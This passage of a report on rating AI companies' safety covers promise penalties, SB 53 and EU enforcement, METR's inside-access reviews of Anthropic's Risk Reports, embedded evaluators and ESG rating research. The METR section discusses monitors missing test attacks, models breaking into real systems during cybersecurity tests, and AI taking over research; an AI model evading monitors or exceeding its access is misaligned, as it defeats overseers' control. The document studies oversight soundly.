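A rater could add a penalty, *c*, for withdrawing the promise. If *c* were 10 points, the promise would be worth making only for a company that put its chance of backing out below about 28%. This would discourage insincere promises, but also sincere ones by companies that can't predict what their rivals will do. A company that had never promised to pause would avoid the penalty and could rank above one that had tried and given up.

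Raters can avoid this by scoring every company against the same list, whatever each has promised, as Stein-Perlman did with his list of actions. Wang and colleagues could do it because all sixteen companies had signed nearly the same text, so no company lost marks for having promised more than its rivals. But under a common list, a company that broke a promise gets the same mark as one that never made it, and a regulator deciding whose assurances to trust needs to know the difference. An index could score what companies do and separately record which promises they kept, changed or broke.

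Such a record would take constant work. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between February and July 2026. The changelog helps, but someone outside the company still has to decide which changes weaken a commitment.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

New laws penalise companies for breaking some of these promises. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to the law firm briefing *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million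 for each violation.

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes developers for ignoring a promise or dropping it quietly, but not for dropping it openly. Anthropic's February announcement, which gave reasons and listed the changes, is roughly the kind of retreat the law allows.

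The fine is also small for the companies it applies to. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. A finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might do more damage through lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it and report to the EU's AI Office. Stein-Perlman's post *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies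 with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a much stronger deterrent than California's.

Stein-Perlman thought SB 53 was too weak to make much difference, though he deferred to experts he trusted who were more optimistic. Anthropic supported the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. Regulators have had little time to test either law, and a vague framework would make a violation hard to prove under either one.

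Companies can also put their legal obligations and their broader promises in separate documents. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The split may just be for clarity, since the policy covers some risks that the laws define differently. But it gives a company a reason to limit the document that regulators enforce to what it is sure it can do, and to put its more ambitious goals in the other. Raters who score the more ambitious document would then be giving points for the promises that a company can break with the least penalty.

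The laws also change what companies deserve credit for. GovAI notes that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU code already require companies to tell regulators. Publishing this information goes further than reporting it privately, but much of the work behind it is no longer voluntary. For large developers in California, an index that gives points for having a safety framework now partly measures whether they obey the law.

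## The METR review of Anthropic: what assessors learn from inside access

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has seen evidence that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have not. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with some passages removed, and it has let METR read fuller versions. METR's reviews therefore give some idea of how an assessment changes when the assessor sees more than the public does.

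### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". In February it had rated that risk "very low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims, which give different kinds of reassurance.

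| Source of reassurance | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Limited capability | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) |
| Alignment | Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm; severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely to be pervasive; the expected harm is low if it appears only in some contexts |
| Safeguards | Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and is "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment |
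| Completeness | The analysis covers the threats that matter; the risk that someone builds misalignment in deliberately is low |

Any one of the factors in the first three rows could make a catastrophe unlikely by itself. For example, a model that can't do serious damage unnoticed is not very dangerous, even if it has bad goals and nobody is watching it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the data behind it, and call their review "relatively lightweight". The review does not fully count as an independent assessment, because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect METR's conclusions.

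### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

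The reason for the low rating matters because capabilities grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance of trying if it is able, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is then the product, 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%. A company whose risk is low because its models lack the capability has to make its case again for every new model, and at some point it will need much better evidence about whether a model would try and whether the safeguards would stop it.

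Safety indices also give companies no credit for having less capable models, and probably shouldn't. Mistral's F does not mean its models are more likely to cause a catastrophe than Anthropic's, which are far more capable. The index grades how careful a company is, while METR estimated the danger. A careful company with very capable models could therefore get a better grade than a careless one with weak models and still pose a higher risk.

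### What the withheld examples changed

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of something the monitors missed could help an attacker, or a future model that reads it in training, evade them. But redactions made for this reason tend to remove bad news. A company can safely publish that its monitor caught 95 of 100 test attacks, but it has the most reason to hide the details of the five that got through. Security is therefore probably somewhat worse than it appears in a redacted document, even if the company is entirely honest.

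A METR staff member had also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page. Assessors could not have found these by reading a safety framework.

### The best grade and an inadequate report

The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic before METR published its review in August. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the AI Safety Index when the review came out. The review doesn't prove the panel wrong, since the panel gave Anthropic only a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to what METR examined.

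Anthropic's first place means that reviewers thought it did more than its rivals, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic could show its models were safe. It would also be a mistake to treat METR's criticism as a sign that Anthropic did worse than companies with no comparable report. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written it down and let outsiders read it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with disclosing a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. An index that lowered Anthropic's grade because of METR's criticism, but not the grade of a company with no comparable report, would discourage companies from asking for reviews.

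Index panels usually learn much less about outside scrutiny. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, and that they had received both early versions and candidates for the final release. A panel can give OpenAI credit for that, but it can't tell from the answer what the testers asked for and didn't get, or whether they thought they had enough time.

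### Deeper access and heavier redaction

On 5 November, METR published two further documents on Anthropic, based on far more evidence. They concern the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up beyond anyone's control. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff.

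In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic chooses that threshold itself and had updated its definition since its previous Risk Report. Whether a model has crossed such a threshold is often the most important fact in a safety framework.

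In the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it believes that Anthropic now improves its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, and that much of the speedup comes from AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

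The thorough review in November was published with most of its best evidence missing, while the lightweight one in October had no redactions. This may be a general problem. The more an assessor sees, the more of it the company will regard as a trade secret, and the more the public has to trust the assessor instead of checking the reasoning. It helps if the assessor can say what kind of evidence is missing, because readers then know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

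Even with inside access, assessors still had to rely on judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

Outside review can also make a company check its own records more carefully. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While assembling material for METR, and before METR had read any of it, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

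### The terms of access

Until recently, companies mostly invited outsiders to test their models rather than to examine the company. OpenAI described its arrangements as open-ended testing, in which outside teams used their own methods to assess a particular capability. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. METR published its misalignment review five days later, but had done the work under the older, narrower terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information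 or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

OpenAI had run a smaller trial over the summer, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two worked on OpenAI's premises for three weeks, under escort and on devices that never left the building. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

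| Arrangement | Scope | Who decides on publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | METR | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve | Covered by the approval |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | Both sides agreed on a broad summary | OpenAI could redact without readers learning of it |
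| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Agreed separately with each | The assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

Anthropic is developing three tiers for assessors, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

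The right to disclose a redaction may matter more than it seems. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer trial, readers of the public summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed nothing or the most important finding. Anthropic's terms give METR this right, so a company that redacts too much under them has to expect METR to say so.

Evaluators also differ in who funds their work. METR is funded by donors and accepts no fees from the companies it assesses, although those companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, it chose as its first embedded evaluator, while the non-profits in its pilots would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in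 an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its staff will know that a harsh finding could hurt a partnership their employer values.

### Talking to evaluators

An assessor inside a company depends on employees who are willing to say where the problems are. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how freely employees can speak. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in October 2026, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

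OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

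The accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. Without seeing the messages and the policies, an outsider can't judge whether that happened or whether dismissal was a fair response. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious in what they tell an assessor, and the assessor would have no way to notice what they leave out.

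Five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with this problem, if the company also tells staff in writing what they may discuss. OpenAI's November agreements include METR, so the dispute did not end their cooperation.

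### Levels of assurance

The terms vary so much that readers can learn little from the phrase "independently assessed." Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

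Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system in which the auditor has limited access. It is close to the best outside testing that companies already commission. The auditor can reach a conclusion about that system but has to rely heavily on what the company supplies. At Levels 2 and 3, auditors examine more, in greater depth, and rely less on the company's word, so they can begin to draw conclusions about the organisation as well as its models. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

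The existing assessments of Anthropic suggest a similar ladder, though its steps don't match the institute's definitions exactly.

| What the assessor sees | Example | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | AI Safety Index | Whether the company describes a practice, and whether its statements conflict |
| The company's full written argument | METR, October 2026 | Whether the argument supports its conclusion if the stated facts are right |
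| Internal data and interviews | METR, November 2026 | Whether the records that the company supplied fit its claims |
| Continuous access, with ways to detect deception | None so far | Whether the company is hiding something important |

The audit that Alaga and colleagues proposed for safety frameworks belongs on the third step. The third and fourth steps differ largely in who selects the evidence. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, 20 of which reveal a serious problem. An assessor who reads 100 records chosen at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 20. If the company picks the 100, the chance can be zero. Employee-like access should help, since METR's staff can look for records themselves.

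### Whether the assessors can be a check

SE Gyges, who criticised the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is the wrong organisation to review Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

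METR's published record is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic has captured it, because an assessor that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would not have written such critical reviews. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, partly because the evidence from an internal survey was weak. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. The October and November reviews were also critical.

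But in both autumn reviews METR agreed that the current risk was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism without having to stop anything. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR found the risk unacceptable weeks before a major release or the stock market listing that Anthropic was preparing. METR could publish that finding but couldn't block the release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic has admitted METR voluntarily.

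The bank comparison also shows how small the team is. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. The main obstacle to a larger team is probably hiring, because people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them are scarce and AI companies want to hire them too. Money is probably less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR is already one of the assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about two of the leading developers.

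Each assessor given inside access adds another way for secrets to leak. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies can cite such incidents as reasons to limit access, and it is hard to tell how much of their caution comes from concern about security and how much from fear of embarrassment.

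The results aren't comparable across companies, which is the most awkward drawback for anyone who wants to rank them. METR has estimated how fast AI research is accelerating at Anthropic but has published no matching figure for OpenAI. The four assessors at OpenAI each have a separate scope, so their reports may not be comparable even with one another. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who considers repeatable tests and expert evaluators important alongside access.

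Assessors can apply the same procedure to several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company start operating outside its control. METR first wrote private reports, and each company approved what METR could disclose about it. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

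Safety indices could use inside assessments without waiting for them to become comparable, by recording the terms of each one: who chose and paid the assessor, what the assessor asked to see and was refused, whether the company could block publication, and whether readers would learn of a redaction. A yes/no indicator for outside assessment would be nearly useless, because it would give the same credit for SecureBio's terms as for METR's. Most of the leading American developers could also soon qualify for that credit, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House accord promising independent evaluation.

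## Environmental, social and governance ratings: disagreement and effects on firms

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score firms on subjects such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the independence of the board. The first rating agency opened in 1983, and investors were using these ratings decades before anyone graded AI companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had promised by 2020 to consider ESG information. Thousands of firms have had ratings for years, so researchers can test what the ratings measure and whether firms respond to them.

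ESG raters face much the same difficulties as the people who grade AI companies. They combine company reports, news stories and official records, which have no common unit, and much of the evidence comes from the rated firm itself. They also have no agreed outcome to check their ratings against. Credit ratings, by contrast, estimate the chance that borrowers will default, and can be checked against actual defaults. Berg and colleagues estimate that credit agencies' ratings correlate at 99%, while ESG ratings agree much less closely.

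### Where the disagreement comes from

Berg and colleagues compared the ratings that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 firms in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Some firms in the top tenth of Sustainalytics' ratings received below-average ratings from another agency.

To find out why the ratings disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or lobbying, and estimated the weight each agency gave each category. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that agencies score the same category differently. Another 38% came from scope, meaning that one agency counts a category that another leaves out. The remaining 6% came from weight, meaning that agencies give the same categories different importance.

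These invented scores out of ten show how each source of disagreement could reverse the order of two firms, A and B. In the last two rows, both raters score firm A at 7 for labour practices and 2 for lobbying, and firm B at 6 for labour practices and 8 for lobbying.

| Source of disagreement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1's scores | Rater 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Judges labour practices by staff turnover | Judges labour practices by lawsuits from staff | A 8, B 4 | A 3, B 7 |
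| Scope | Counts labour practices only | Counts labour practices and lobbying equally | A 7, B 6 | A 4.5, B 7 |
| Weight | 90% labour practices, 10% lobbying | 50% each | A 6.5, B 6.2 | A 4.5, B 7 |

In the first row, A keeps its staff but often faces them in court, while B loses staff but rarely faces them in court. Both raters are right about the facts they looked at. Berg and colleagues find this kind of disagreement the most troubling because, although raters can reasonably differ about which subjects matter, a rating should ultimately rest on facts that anyone can establish. Agencies differed even on simple public facts. Their scores for whether a firm's chair and chief executive are different people correlated at only 0.59.

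How much disagreement is classed as measurement rather than scope depends on how broad the categories are. Sustainalytics has 21 indicators on supply chains and S&P Global has three, so some of the difference classed as measurement in that category is really a difference in coverage. When Berg and colleagues split the disagreement by another method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight was minor under both methods. If AI safety indices are similar, their designers would gain more from agreeing on what counts as evidence for each item than from debating weights. Scope probably matters more among AI raters than among ESG raters, since SaferAI scores only safety frameworks and others cover much more.

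An agency that gave a firm a good score on one subject also tended to give it good scores on others. This halo effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in firms instead of subjects, and carry their overall impression of a firm from one subject to the next. Another is that, as S&P Global told Berg and colleagues, some raters use questionnaires and don't let a firm score well on an indicator if it leaves the matching question blank, however good its practice is. Overall impressions could also affect grades in the AI Safety Index, because one reviewer may grade the same company in several domains.

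### Why more disclosure can bring more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) compared three agencies' ESG ratings of 5,637 firms between 2004 and 2016 with Bloomberg's score for how much each firm disclosed. The more a firm disclosed, the more the agencies disagreed about it, whereas credit agencies and stock analysts tend to agree more about firms that disclose more.

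Their explanation is that agencies make similar assumptions about firms that don't disclose. If a firm publishes nothing on a subject that is important in its industry, the agencies probably all assume that it performs badly. If the subject is minor, they assume that it is average. But once the firm publishes its rate of workplace injuries, each agency has to decide whether that rate is good. Agencies that agree about a firm that has published nothing may therefore be making the same assumption, without knowing how the firm performs.

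Firms often choose how much to disclose, so the correlation alone doesn't show that disclosure causes disagreement. Christensen and colleagues found much stronger evidence by studying countries and stock exchanges that made disclosure compulsory at different times. After a mandate took effect, disagreement increased for the firms it covered, relative to firms it did not cover.

In a summary for investors, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi write that agencies disagree less about inputs, such as whether a firm has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. They worry that this could lead raters to favour inputs, which may have no real effect. People who grade AI companies are tempted to favour inputs for the same reason.

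AI raters don't seem to agree on what to assume when a company doesn't disclose something. The AI Safety Index's reviewers were split over whether Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish little, had passed some domains. ESG agencies also disagree most about the firms with the lowest average ratings, somewhat less about the highest-rated firms, and least about those in the middle. This is awkward for investors, who mostly want to find the best firms or avoid the worst.

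### Scores that follow size and promises

Large firms can afford staff to collect data and answer questionnaires. Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, found that Thomson Reuters' ratings rose with a firm's size, its resources for providing data and the amount of data available about it. They asked whether the ratings simply favour large firms. Refinitiv, the successor to that database, claimed in 2022 to have corrected the bias. According to Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, two of the three researchers and a new co-author checked this claim and found that the bias had grown since 2019.

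Large firms may also behave better, perhaps because more people are watching them, and that would produce the same correlation. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) reports that the correlation varies in strength between agencies, and that many combinations of agency and industry show no significant relationship.

*Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) offers a more direct test by separating what firms promise from what they do. Using data on 9,130 firms in 77 countries, Bams and van der Kroft calculated an aspiration score from reports, policies, procedures and targets, and a performance score from measured outcomes and controversies. They then checked both scores against US government records. Firms that released more toxic waste had lower performance scores but similar aspiration scores.

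Ratings from MSCI, FTSE, S&P and Sustainalytics all rose with firms' aspirations, meaning their policies and targets, but not with their performance, and two fell very slightly as performance improved. For example, firms with policies and targets on carbon dioxide had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Actual emissions made no significant difference at three of the agencies. At S&P, a 1% cut in emissions went with a gain of 0.00021 points, so halving emissions would add about 0.015 points, a tenth of the smallest gain from having policies and targets.

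Bams and van der Kroft do not criticise the agencies for this, because they think the ratings identify firms that have begun to change. Firms with higher aspirations tended to perform better later, over periods of up to 15 years. They met goals for green investment about three times faster than targets for cutting emissions. The link between aspirations and later performance is a reason to give some credit for promises, though the firms that set targets might have improved anyway. It is a weaker reason in AI, where a company can replace a promise long before anyone could see whether it would have kept it.

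Their scoring method might suit AI safety indices because it requires no weights. One firm beats another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A firm's score is the number of firms it beats minus the number that beat it. On the six domain grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic beats OpenAI, OpenAI beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats the other six. So, based on the published letter grades, no choice of domain weights would change the order of the top three. Meta's fourth place depends on the weights, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have better grades for current harms.

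### Whether ratings predict conduct

KLD recorded each firm's environmental strengths and concerns separately, so Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, could test each against the firm's later conduct. Firms with more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more violations of environmental rules, but strengths predicted neither. They also found that KLD could have made better use of public data.

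A likely reason for the difference is that a concern usually reflects something that has already happened, while a strength may be only a programme or a plan. If the same is true of AI companies, a record of incidents and broken promises would predict their conduct better than praise for a well-written policy. But even bad marks have limited value as a warning. In *Imitate or Differentiate?*, which compares competing agencies' ratings, firms with high and low ratings were equally likely to be involved in later scandals.

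### How firms respond to a bad rating

The most encouraging evidence comes from KLD's decision to rate more firms, which let Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, observe how firms reacted to their new ratings. An earlier version of the paper, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 American firms. Those with poor environmental ratings cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply improved the most.

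American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not anyone rates them, so a firm could not have produced this result just by writing a better environmental policy. Some of the improvement may still be chance, because a firm that gets a bad rating after an unusually dirty year will probably be cleaner the next year anyway. Comparing it with unrated firms solves this problem only if some of them had equally dirty years. But Chicago Booth Review describes later research suggesting that ratings have spillover effects, and if these reach unrated firms, the comparison understates what the ratings achieved.

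A good rating may make a firm complacent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourably rated firms performed worse afterwards. The researchers concluded that the ratings had caused the decline. Chance could also explain it, since a firm that earns its rating in an unusually good year will tend to do worse later.

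### What happens when MSCI changes a rating

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023), in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, studied 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of American firms between 2013 and 2020. MSCI grades firms from CCC to AAA relative to others in their industry, so a firm can be downgraded because its rivals improved. The researchers compared firms before and after a rating change, using firms whose ratings had not changed as a control group. This method measures the effect of a new rating only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

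| What they measured | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the firm owned by ESG funds, two years later | 13.1% lower | 17.1% higher |
| Largest effect on share returns | −3.78%, after 19 months | +2.62%, after 22 months |
| Capital spending | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Environmental and social practices | No significant change | No significant change |
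| Governance practices | Improved | Got worse |

Investors reacted much more than the firms did, though the investors' reaction involved little money. The American funds in the study owned about 0.03% of the average firm, so a 13.1% drop in their holdings amounted to roughly 0.004% of its shares. The larger movement in share prices suggests that other investors also paid attention to the ratings.

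Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggest that firms changed only their governance because governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social ones. That would fit Chatterji and Toffel's finding about cheap improvements. But Berg, Heeb and Kölbel measured practices with MSCI's own scores for how well a firm manages each issue, and MSCI bases these partly on what firms disclose. Their study therefore can't fully separate firms that changed their governance from firms that only described it better.

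Bams and van der Kroft are more optimistic about investors' influence. Among firms that were still improving their conduct, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share owned by signatories of the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment was associated with 7.1% more patents for technology that limits climate change and a cost of equity about 0.27 percentage points lower. These investors may have picked firms that were already about to innovate, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a comparison around rating changes. However, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel followed capital spending for only two years, which may be too short for a firm to replace its equipment.

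Both studies measure financial effects, which can occur without any change in a firm's conduct. Sustainalytics once recalibrated its method, which changed firms' ratings even though the firms were the same. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, found that a one-standard-deviation change in rating moved share returns by about 1% a month for a time, largely because retail investors relied on the ratings blindly. Firms whose share prices fell responded by buying back shares, which does not help workers or the environment.

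Changes of method can also mislead researchers. Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025), in *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, warn that many commercial databases overwrite old ratings with restated ones. Researchers who use those databases might wrongly conclude that higher ratings lead firms to accumulate assets. To avoid this, they built a dataset of ratings as they stood at the time. Publishers of AI safety indices can help future researchers by keeping every edition's original grades and supporting evidence available.

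### Regulating the raters

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators harmonise what firms disclose and require agencies to sort their data into a common set of categories. Agencies would keep their own methods, but investors could see exactly where two ratings differ. Harmonised disclosure may not reduce disagreement, though. Christensen and colleagues found that disclosure mandates increased it, and they argue that raters also need clear benchmarks for good performance.

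A regulator could go further and impose a single rating method. This would make ratings agree without making them more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single method because it would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones.

The European Union adopted a regulation on ESG raters in 2024, which applies from July 2026. It requires agencies to obtain authorisation from the EU's securities markets authority, publish information about their methods and manage conflicts of interest. It also restricts them from working as consultants, but does not tell them how to rate. A similar rule for AI safety indices would have covered SaferAI's double role as G42's adviser and rater, but would do little about companies that supply all the evidence about themselves.

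### Which conditions AI companies share

Some fund managers have to favour firms with good ESG ratings, but no large fund is known to choose AI companies by their safety grades. Several of the graded companies also have no publicly traded shares for such a fund to sell. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could make investors more important. But in the MSCI study, rating changes moved money and barely affected what firms did, so the lack of investor pressure may matter less than it seems.

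AI companies know who is rating them, but no single rating clearly matters most. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel compared five major ESG ratings and found that, after accounting for MSCI's, the other four explained nothing more about American ESG funds' holdings. A firm that wants those funds' money therefore knows which rating to improve. An AI company whose marks differ between indices gets a mixed signal about what to fix, and can quote whichever mark is best.

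The most important difference between environmental ratings and AI safety grades is that environmental ratings can be checked against emissions. Chatterji and Toffel could test whether ratings changed conduct because factories reported their toxic emissions independently of KLD. AI safety has no equivalent measure, so when an AI company's grade improves, outsiders can't look up a separate figure to see whether the company has become safer. Counts of serious incidents come closest, but they depend largely on companies' own reports.

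There are also too few AI companies for this kind of research. Chatterji and Toffel studied hundreds of firms, and Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied thousands of rating changes. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, and too few leading developers are outside it to form a good comparison group. These methods would probably not detect even a substantial effect of the index on safety.

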